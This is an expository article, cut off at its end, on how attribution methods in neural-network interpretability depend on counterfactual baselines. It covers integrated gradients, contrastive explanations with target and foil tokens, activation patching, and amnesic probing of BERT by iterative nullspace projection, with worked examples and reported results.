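# Counterfactual baselines in mechanistic attribution

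## What is a counterfactual baseline, and why does an attribution need one?

An attribution is a claim that some part of a computation is responsible for some share of its result. Researchers who study neural networks make such claims about the words of a prompt, the pixels of an image and, in the field of mechanistic interpretability, the internal parts of the network. Each claim rests on a comparison between what the network did and what it would have done if something had been different. The counterfactual baseline is the alternative in that comparison: another output, another input or another internal state. (Machine-learning papers also use "baseline" for a simple model that a new one has to beat, which is a different thing.)

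Everyday blame works in the same way. A traveller who blames traffic for a missed train is comparing the journey with the same journey on clear roads. If she blames her late start instead, she is comparing it with an earlier departure in the same traffic. Both explanations may be right. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied this observation to neural networks. Blaming a cause involves comparing the outcome with one in which the cause is absent, so an attribution method needs a way to represent absence. A network's inputs are numbers, and no number means "absent" by itself, so someone has to decide what will represent it.

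### What happens in a forward pass

Most of the networks discussed here are transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Each position in the text then has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

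After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The whole computation from prompt to probabilities is a forward pass, and any number or list of numbers that the network computes along the way is an activation.

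An experimenter can halt a forward pass at some activation a, overwrite it with another value a′, and let the rest of the computation run on. The notation for this is do(a = a′), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, and it means that a takes the value a′ whatever its usual causes would have made it. The effect that the experimenter attributes to a is then

effect of a = y − y[do(a = a′)]

where y is the output of the untouched forward pass, usually a logit or a probability. The value a′ is the baseline, and until someone has chosen it the second term has no value.

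In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading every attribution as causal. Most of these methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and the results predict the effect of an outside intervention only under further assumptions about where the data come from. This concern applies less to overwriting an activation, because the experimenter intervenes on the mechanism under study. The measured effect is a causal effect on that network's output, but this doesn't establish that a′ was a sensible alternative.

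### One prediction, three attributions

Attribution needs a baseline even when the function is simple. For example, y = 3a + 2b equals 8 when a = 2 and b = 1. Most people would attribute 6 of the 8 to a and the other 2 to b. That is correct if the baseline sets both inputs to zero, but other baselines give different answers.

| Baseline (a′, b′) | y at the baseline | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Sum |
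|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 9 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

Against the baseline (0, 0), a contributes three times as much as b. Against (2, 0), a contributes nothing because it already has its baseline value. Against (1, 3), b has the larger contribution, and it is negative. Changing the baseline therefore changes the ranking of the inputs and the sign of b's contribution, even though the function stays the same. Every row is correct, because its contributions add up to the difference between 8 and the value of y at the baseline.

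In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) give the general rule for a linear function. An input x with weight w contributes w(x − x′), where x′ is its baseline value. People who use the familiar product wx assume a baseline of zero without mentioning it. Mamalakis et al. argue that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline, for simple models as much as for deep ones.

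The same implicit zero baseline appears in transformers. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all attention and MLP blocks. One can then multiply a single block's output by the final matrix's column for "Rome" to get that block's contribution to the "Rome" logit. This contribution is measured relative to a forward pass in which the block adds nothing to the final sum. A block that adds the same large vector on every prompt could therefore score highly even though its output carries no information about the current prompt.

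Mamalakis and his co-authors also show how much the choice of baseline can change an attribution in a real application. They trained a small network to estimate the global mean temperature, with year-to-year climate noise removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C. With a baseline of all zeros, for which the network's output was close to 0°C, the attribution fell mostly on a broad band between 55° south and 55° north, which is roughly the region that keeps the Earth from freezing. With the average map for 1850–1880 (14.1°C) as the baseline, it fell on the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas and the midlatitude oceans, and much of the deep tropics dropped out. With the map for 2025 (15.7°C), the contributions had to add up to −0.3°C, and with the average for 2070–2100 (18°C), to −2.6°C, so most of the globe now contributed negatively.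 Zero is a very common default baseline, but it is of little use to a climate scientist who wants to know where warming appears.

### Choosing a baseline is choosing a question

In language models the alternatives are prompts, which makes it easier to see what question each comparison answers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The model's activations on this prompt encode that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Comparing them with the activations on the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark, so it traces where the model represents the language. A comparison with "The Louvre is in" keeps the language fixed and traces where the model represents the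 landmark and recalls facts about it. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" traces the choice of which attribute to recall.

A component that registers only that the text is English would matter in the comparison with the Italian prompt but not in the comparison with the Louvre prompt. The Louvre experiment therefore can't show whether the model uses that component to complete the sentence.

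*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that the person who wants an attribution to inputs should choose the reference deliberately, because the attribution explains a prediction only in contrast to that reference. For example, someone who wonders why an automatic grader gave an essay a B+ should compare it only with essays that got an A−. The paper also examines a model that estimates the risk of default on a loan. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28 and so rejected the application. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received a contribution of 0.00 when the reference was all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively when it was only the accepted ones. The second set of contributions is small, but it shows that the three features were part of the reason for the rejection when the applicant is compared with those who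 were accepted.

Averaging over many references avoids the need to choose one, but the average can hide an input's effect. Merrick and Taly found this in a model of hourly bicycle hire that predicted 210 rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average contribution of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest contribution of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its contributions were positive against some references and negative against others, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

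A baseline that is an average has a different weakness, because it may not describe anything real. Shapley values, a widely used way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, commonly use the model's average prediction as their reference. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible input that produces that average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about using the mean state of a physical system that never passes through its mean.

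### The dispute over reference images

Researchers first debated much of this over images, and particularly over integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and his co-authors introduced in a 2017 paper. The method addresses a problem with the obvious measure of an input's influence, the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the input is nudged. The gradient can miss an input's influence where the network's output has levelled off. The paper's example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for the output, even though it produced all of it.

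Their remedy is to walk in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and to average the gradient on the way:

contribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x)

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a contribution of 1, the full change in the output. For a linear function, the slope is the same everywhere and the formula reduces to w(x − x′). In general, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

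Two attribution methods can still give different results from the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, while a method that switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, and averages over the possible orders, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and his co-authors admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

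"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline input that has a score near zero and contains no signal. It uses a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text. The paper acknowledges that the all-zero embedding does not correspond to any valid input, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limiting case of an unimportant word.

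*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) criticises the use of a black image as the baseline. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any pixel that has the baseline's colour, so the black parts of a killer whale can never count towards the prediction "killer whale". Changing the baseline's colour only moves the problem to other pixels. The problem is more serious in the paper's medical example. If a model predicts danger from blood sugar and the baseline is zero, a patient's reading of zero is assigned no contribution to the prediction, even though it would be fatal.

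The alternatives to a single-colour baseline have their own drawbacks. The image farthest from the original in pixel values avoids the problem of colour, but it contains a lot of information about the original and represents absence poorly. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposed expected gradients, which averages over many reference images from the training data so that no single pixel value is unimportant by definition.

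Sturmfels and his co-authors compared the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. They removed the pixels that each variant ranked highest and measured how fast the network's score for the right class fell. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines, and so did the blurred image, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This kind of test can't settle which baseline is best, because it has to replace the removed pixels with something and so needs a baseline of its own. They did not name a best baseline.

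Later work has made more progress by narrowing the question. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, worked with medical images in which the disease can itself be an absence, such as missing pressure waves in a recording of the gullet. An all-zero baseline then matches the diseased region, where it should differ. They instead used a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline. On three medical datasets, the resulting attributions were more faithful to the classifier than those from zeros, blur, noise or averaged training images. Part of this improvement follows from the arithmetic, because a baseline that differs from the input only in the diseased region must give every other pixel a contribution of zero. A better reason to use the healthy image is that a doctor wants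 to know why the model classed the image as diseased rather than healthy. For a question like "why killer whale?", no comparable baseline exists until someone specifies the alternative to killer whale.

### Output, input and activation

An attribution can use a contrast in three places. At the output, researchers compare the token the model predicted with another it might have predicted. At the input, they compare the actual prompt or image with an altered one, as in integrated gradients. Inside the network, they compare an activation with a replacement. Researchers have no standard replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists zeros, averages, added noise and values from other inputs among those in use.

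| Method | Where the contrast enters | What happened | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Output | The predicted token (the target) | Another token (the foil) |
| Amnesic probing | Activation | The representation as the model computed it | The same representation with one property erased |
| Causal mediation analysis | Input and activation | The original prompt, and a component's activation on it | An altered prompt, and the component's activation on that |
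| Activation and path patching | Activation, usually by way of a second input | A component's activation in one run | Its activation from another run |

The table lists the contrast that distinguishes each method, but a single experiment can contain more than one. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, copy an activation from the Louvre prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt and measure how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. This contrasts the original activation with its replacement, one prompt with another, and "Rome" with "Paris". Scoring the same patch by "Rome" against "Milan" would measure something else, since nothing about the Louvre would make the model favor "Milan".

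## Why did the model predict this token instead of that one?

A language model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and someone asks why. They might want to know why the next word ends in "-ing" (unlike "bark"), why it is something dogs do (unlike "crying"), or why it is something people want to stop (unlike "walking"). A contrastive explanation names both the target, "barking", and the foil, the token it is compared with.

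The idea comes from the philosophy of explanation. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India that a local peasant attributes to drought and a World Health Organization official attributes to the government's failure to stock food. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India rather than some other country had one. On Lipton's account, a good answer to "why this rather than that?" usually cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative, or foil. A runner's steroids can explain why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat a rival who took them too.

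Lipton claims that many why-questions are contrastive, while Hilton (1991) holds that nobody can understand a causal question without knowing the contrast it presupposes. Even on Lipton's weaker claim, a foil makes a vague question easier to answer. It is hard to say what would have been different if a winning runner had lost, because he could have lost in countless ways, but it is easier if he had lost to a particular rival. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so "why not something else?" is at least as vague.

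A contrastive explanation differs from a counterfactual one, which is a change to the prompt that would make the model predict the foil. For example, replacing "dog" with "baby" might produce "crying". A contrastive explanation scores each word of the original prompt by how much it favoured "barking" over "crying", although measuring this may still require altering the prompt.

### Three ways to score a contrast

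Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing methods for this purpose. Each method gives every input token a saliency score for how much it contributed to the output. In the formulas below, q(t) and q(f) are the model's outputs for the target and the foil, usually their logits, and xᵢ is the embedding of input token i. The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values in a list of numbers. The difference Δq is the output on the full prompt minus the output when zeros replace xᵢ.

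| Method | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇q(t)‖ | ‖∇q(t) − ∇q(f)‖ |
| Gradient × input | ∇q(t) · xᵢ | (∇q(t) − ∇q(f)) · xᵢ |
| Input erasure | Δq(t) | Δq(t) − Δq(f) |

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding, but it doesn't show whether the token helped or hurt the target. Gradient × input gives a signed estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the model is linear along the way. Erasure measures that fall directly, which requires another forward pass for each token.

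For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive score is the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. The contrastive gradient norm instead subtracts the foil's gradient from the target's and then takes the norm. If a token's embedding affects the target and the foil in exactly the same way, the gradients cancel and the score is zero. If it affects them equally strongly but in opposite directions, the score is large, whereas subtracting one norm from the other would give zero.

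With logits as the outputs, these scores explain the logit difference, which is also a common yardstick in activation patching. It has a simple relation to probability. Let z(v) be the logit of token v, and let Z be the sum of e^z(v) over the whole vocabulary. The softmax gives each token the probability e^z(v)/Z, so

log p(t) − log p(f) = [z(t) − log Z] − [z(f) − log Z] = z(t) − z(f)

The other tokens in the vocabulary affect the probabilities of the target and the foil only through the softmax normalizer Z, which cancels in the ratio of the two. A logit difference of 1 therefore means that the model gives the target about 2.7 times the foil's probability.

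An ordinary score for a single logit has no such meaning. If a word raises every logit by 5, no probability changes, but the word still gets an erasure score of 5. Explaining log p(t) instead of z(t) avoids this problem, but it brings in foils that nobody chose. The gradient of the log-probability is

∇ log p(t) = the sum over all tokens v of p(v) × [∇z(t) − ∇z(v)]

The gradient of a token's log-probability is an average of the contrastive gradients against every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability under the model. Explaining "barking" by its log-probability therefore mixes the evidence favoring it over "bark" with the evidence favoring it over "crying" and "walking". A word that matters against one alternative can be averaged out, as with the average over reference inputs in the bicycle-hire model.

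### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the following made-up logits for the next token after "Can you stop the dog from", first with the full prompt and then with one word erased.

| Prompt | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Ordinary score | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 9 | 6 | 7 | | | |
| "from" erased | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
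| "dog" erased | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "stop" erased | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The ordinary score ranks "from" first, because erasing it lowers the logit of "barking" by 5. But erasing it also lowers "crying" and "walking" by 5, since all three are verbs in "-ing", so the contrastive scores for "from" are zero. Erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and doesn't change "crying", so "dog" explains why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". It doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "walking", because dogs also walk. "Stop" explains that preference, because people rarely ask anyone to stop a dog from walking.

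Yin and Neubig report the same pattern for GPT-2 on this prompt. Ordinary gradient × input usually gave the highest score to the token just before the prediction. The contrastive version highlighted "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

The foil is the baseline for the output, but two of the methods also need a baseline for the input. Both use the all-zero embedding, as integrated gradients does for text, and a different replacement can change the score. If "baby" replaces "dog" in the example, the logit of "barking" might fall to 2 and that of "crying" rise to 10. The contrastive score of "dog" would then be (9 − 2) − (6 − 10) = 11 instead of 3, because it would also include how much "baby" raises the logit of "crying". The gradient norm needs no replacement, but only because it measures sensitivity to small changes in a word's embedding rather than the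 effect of removing the word.

### Do the scores find the right words?

Yin and Neubig tested the scores on sentences where the right explanation is known in advance. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ by one word, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. In the pair "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", the target is "themselves", the foil is "herself", and the word that decides between them is "teenagers". The experiment covered two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), and five grammatical phenomena divided into 12 narrower patterns (the full results list 11).

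Three metrics measure how well the scores match the evidence. The dot product adds up the scores of the deciding words. "Probes needed" counts how many other words one would check, going from the highest score down, before reaching a deciding word. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1/rank of the first deciding word, so it is 1 when that word always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. For the "teenagers" pattern in GPT-2, making erasure contrastive raised the dot product from −0.349 to 0.604 and reduced the probes needed from 0.704 to 0.136.

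The contrastive scores matched the evidence better on average than the ordinary scores in both models, but the results for individual patterns are less consistent. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank in GPT-2 for four patterns, along with the average distance in tokens between the deciding word and the target.

| Example (target/foil) | Distance | Random scores | Gradient × input, ordinary → contrastive | Erasure, ordinary → contrastive |
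|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 → 0.631 | 0.434 → 0.502 |
| Many teenagers were helping themselves/herself | 2.90 | 0.741 | 0.497 → 0.860 | 0.728 → 0.951 |
| Tracy praises those lucky guys/guy | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 → 0.482 | 0.583 → 0.680 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse/mice | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.984 → 0.507 | 0.628 → 0.352 |

Random scores do well on some patterns because the sentences are short. Ordinary gradient × input does worse than random scores in the first three rows. In the last row, it is nearly perfect, and the contrastive version is much worse.

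For most of the methods, adding a foil helped more when the evidence was farther away. Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations better capture decisions that depend on distant context. Part of the trend probably has the simpler cause that a method that nearly always ranks the last word first will look excellent whenever the last word is the right answer, as "this" is in the sentence about the mouse.

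That doesn't explain why the contrastive scores did so poorly there, since "this" is the only word that rules out "mice". The results also depend on the model, as contrast improved erasure from 0.548 to 0.755 on the same pattern in GPT-Neo. Because the test scores explanations by their agreement with English grammar, a low score could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it correctly shows the model relying on some other cue.

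*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* applied the same kind of test to its own contrastive scores for GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models. Its method divides the logit difference, rather than a single logit, among the input tokens. Using the difference also helps with the implicit zero baseline for a block's contribution to the "Rome" logit. A block that raises "Rome" and "Paris" equally on every prompt no longer gets credit, although one that always favours "Rome" still does.

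### Do they help people?

In their second test, Yin and Neubig showed ten graduate students in machine learning a prompt and two candidate tokens, and asked which token GPT-2 had preferred. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "black" and "green". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 answers in total. The model's preference was wrong in half of the sentences, so knowing the right word did not help on average.

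| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

Contrastive explanations improved the students' accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050), and the students were still close to guessing when the model was wrong. The task also favoured these explanations, because they address exactly this kind of choice between two tokens. The students' opinion of erasure changed far more than their accuracy.

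Much of the interest in contrastive explanations comes from the belief that they resemble the explanations people give. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief with short biographies of people in five medical occupations. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already applied its own contrastive method to biographies from the same source. That method erases a feature, then keeps only the part of the model's internal representation that separates the predicted occupation from one alternative. It measures the feature's importance by the resulting change in the two occupations' probabilities.

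Eberle and his co-authors asked some people to mark the words that showed why someone was, say, a nurse, and others to mark the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. The second group marked about four words instead of eight. For one surgeon, they left out "medical degree", which a physician would have too. Otherwise the two groups chose much the same words, and annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as those who answered the same one.

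Ordinary and contrastive explanations computed from models matched these human choices about equally well. Eberle and colleagues computed both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from an output score and divides it among the activations of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. Across all five occupations, switching from ordinary to contrastive explanations changed agreement with people by at most 0.06. From this, the researchers concluded that people don't necessarily explain contrastively.

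The result may depend on the small number of alternatives. When a text can only be positive or negative, the foil is obvious, and on two such sentiment datasets the ordinary and contrastive scores correlated above 0.99. With five occupations, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 for RoBERTa, which chooses from a fixed list of labels. It was only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes its answer as text and so chooses from a whole vocabulary. This suggests that contrast matters more for language models than for classifiers, as Yin and Neubig had argued. According to the paper, datasets with hundreds of closely related labels might give different results.

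### Choosing the foil

People seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, when they ask why something happened. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". Thirst is a good explanation of why he drank water rather than nothing, but a bad explanation of why he drank water rather than tea. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) examines how people and language models infer the foil the questioner had in mind. In attribution, someone has to specify the foil, and each prompt allows as many contrastive explanations as there are other tokens in the vocabulary.

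Many foils give similar explanations. Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each target, they computed explanations on 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles and grouped the foils whose explanations were alike. With "he" as the target, "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group. With "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian" and "Italian". The groups differ from those that embedding similarity alone would give, since the nearest neighbours of "she" also include "he", "they" and "it". Someone asking about gender can therefore expect much the same result with "she" or "her" as the foil, but would be asking a different question with a foil from another group.

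For debugging, the natural foil is the token the model should have produced. Lipton makes a similar point about a car that belches black smoke. A full list of the causes of the smoke would include many that the engine needs to run at all, so it helps more to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied this approach to the mistakes of recent open models on standard benchmarks. They found the token where an answer first went wrong and compared it with a token that would have corrected the answer. They then used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the difference in their logits among the words of the prompt.

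In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after its first few words, where "and" would have been acceptable. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not make the comma less likely, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did. Masking about two of the highest-scoring words was enough, on average, to turn the model away from its mistake, so the explanations had some predictive value. Mathematical errors were harder, and many remained unexplained.

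The main difficulty was finding a foil. Tan and colleagues searched the model's ten most likely tokens for one that would lead back to a correct answer. If there was none, they tried a stronger model's top ten, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand. They also required a logit difference above 1, to avoid explaining a preference that rounding errors could have produced. About two thirds of the failures on an instruction-following benchmark and an agent benchmark had no acceptable foil, as did over a third of those in mathematics and coding. After all the checks, between 17% and 41% of the failures on each benchmark were left to analyse. The method may therefore work less well on typical failures than on these, which a single token could have repaired.

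To see how much the choice of foil mattered, they tried three other plausible foils in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten words that contributed most to the mistake stayed the same. This doesn't show that an arbitrary foil would do, because 12 cases are few and plausible substitutes for one token are likely to belong to the same group of foils. A better foil also doesn't help when a mistake builds up over several steps of reasoning. Tan and his co-authors suggest comparing whole phrases or steps instead, because there may be no single token at which the answer went wrong.

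## What does a model lose when a property is erased from its representation?

A researcher can test whether the word "dog" mattered by removing it from the prompt. Removing the fact that a missing word must be a verb is harder, because no edit to a sentence can remove a part of speech without changing anything else. Amnesic probing instead makes the comparison inside the network. Its counterfactual baseline is the model's own representation of a word with one property removed.

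### From probing to amnesic probing

The method grew out of probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of a finished model. If the probe does much better than the majority rate (the accuracy of always guessing the most common label), they conclude that the model encodes the property. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the representation by a weight, add up the results, and choose a label from the total.

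A probe can find information that no later part of the model uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier findings that suggest this is a practical concern. Hewitt and Liang gave words consistent but meaningless labels and found that probes often learned those too. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

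Elazar and his co-authors therefore proposed to erase the property and see what happens to the model's main task. If h is the original representation and h¬Z is the same representation without property Z, then

effect of Z = accuracy using h − accuracy using h¬Z

Erasing a property is a narrower intervention than ablating a whole attention head or layer, which removes everything the component carries. It is also harder, because nobody knows in advance where in h the property is.

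### Iterative nullspace projection

To find and remove the property, Elazar et al. used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove gender bias from word representations. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations. Its weights form a vector w.
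2. Remove from each representation x its component along w, so that x becomes x − (w·x / w·w)w. The product of w and the new vector is always zero, so this classifier now gives every word the same score. (The vectors that w multiplies to zero are its nullspace.)
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, remove its direction as well, and continue until a new classifier does hardly better than the majority rate.

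For a property with 41 values, each classifier has 41 weight vectors, and each round can remove that many directions.

In a made-up example, each word is represented by two numbers, with the nouns at (1, 0) and (1, 4) and the verbs at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two classes uses only the first number, so w = (1, 0). Projection sets the first number to zero, which moves the nouns to (0, 0) and (0, 4) and the verbs to (0, 0) and (0, −4). A second classifier, with w = (0, 1), can still label three of the four words correctly, compared with a majority rate of two out of four. Removing that direction too moves all four words to (0, 0), which erases the part of speech along with everything else that distinguished the words.

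### Two controls

A drop in accuracy after erasure could mean only that the model is sensitive to any damage to its representation. Elazar and colleagues use two controls for this. In the first, they remove the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this lowers accuracy as much, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

In the second, which they call the selectivity control, they restore the property by attaching 32 extra numbers to each erased representation, with a different set for each value of the property. They then fine-tune the part of the model that follows. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

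The second control does not settle whether erasure removed only the target property. When the model is given the correct label and fine-tuned a little, accuracy often rises above its original level, but the same treatment raised it by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased. Recovery shows that a retrained model can do the task when given the label. Elazar and his co-authors acknowledge that unrelated information may still be missing.

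### What BERT lost

The experiments used BERT, an early transformer that learned to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. Each of its representations is a list of 768 numbers. The table gives results for the final layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, and named entities are names of things such as people and places.

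| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority rate) | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
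| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, whereas removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. The clearest negative result is for phrase boundaries, which a probe could identify far more often than chance. Erasing them slightly improved word prediction and hardly changed the model's whole probability distribution, which rules out a large change that accuracy alone would miss.

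Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage done by erasure (p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general. Phrase boundaries were easy to read out, but erasing them made no difference. That one counterexample is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that erasure will do damage.

Erasing dependency labels caused the largest drop in accuracy, but it provides some of the weakest evidence. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and a representation with so little left would fail at almost any task. Removing random dimensions instead left an accuracy of 12.31%, only about 5 points higher than erasing the labels did, and giving the labels back didn't restore the original accuracy.

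The case is weaker still when BERT can't see the word. In this masked setting, which is closer to how BERT was trained, its original accuracy was 56.98%. Erasing dependency labels and removing random directions both reduced it to 4.67%. INLP had removed 820 directions by the paper's count, more than the representation has dimensions, so probably nothing was left either way. Erasing coarse part of speech still reduced accuracy more than random removal did, to 33.28% compared with 54.55%.

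### Which words and which layers

Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy much more for some kinds of words than for others. In the masked setting, accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners (words like "the" and "a"), but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. This makes sense, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves a handful of candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

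The errors fit this explanation. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" after erasure. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, a tagger classed 200 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs before erasure and 3,982 afterwards. This is better evidence than the fall in accuracy alone, because there is no particular reason to expect general damage to replace function words with nouns and verbs.

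Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from one layer at a time and let the later layers run. When BERT could see the word, a probe could read coarse part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but erasing it did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. When the word was masked, erasing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. The result for visible words conflicts with a well-known earlier account, which placed part of speech in BERT's early layers based on where information is easiest to extract.

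### Does erasure remove too little?

INLP stops when linear classifiers can no longer detect the property, but nonlinear classifiers may still detect it. In *Null It Out*, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after erasure, but a small neural network still separated them with 85.0% accuracy.

Later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover the erased property too. When Elazar et al. erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the following layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Erasure from an early layer may therefore show little effect because the model has rebuilt the property.

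The objection is weaker for the final-layer results, because the only remaining step is the matrix multiplication that produces the logits, which can make little use of nonlinear traces. The objection also matters more for negative results than positive ones. If erasing the linear information changes the predictions, leftover nonlinear information doesn't undo that change.

Amnesic probing could use a nonlinear erasure method instead of INLP. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes one that follows the gradients of a neural-network probe rather than the weights of a linear one. Such methods may be limited, however. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *LEACE* that nobody can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated.

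### Does it remove too much?

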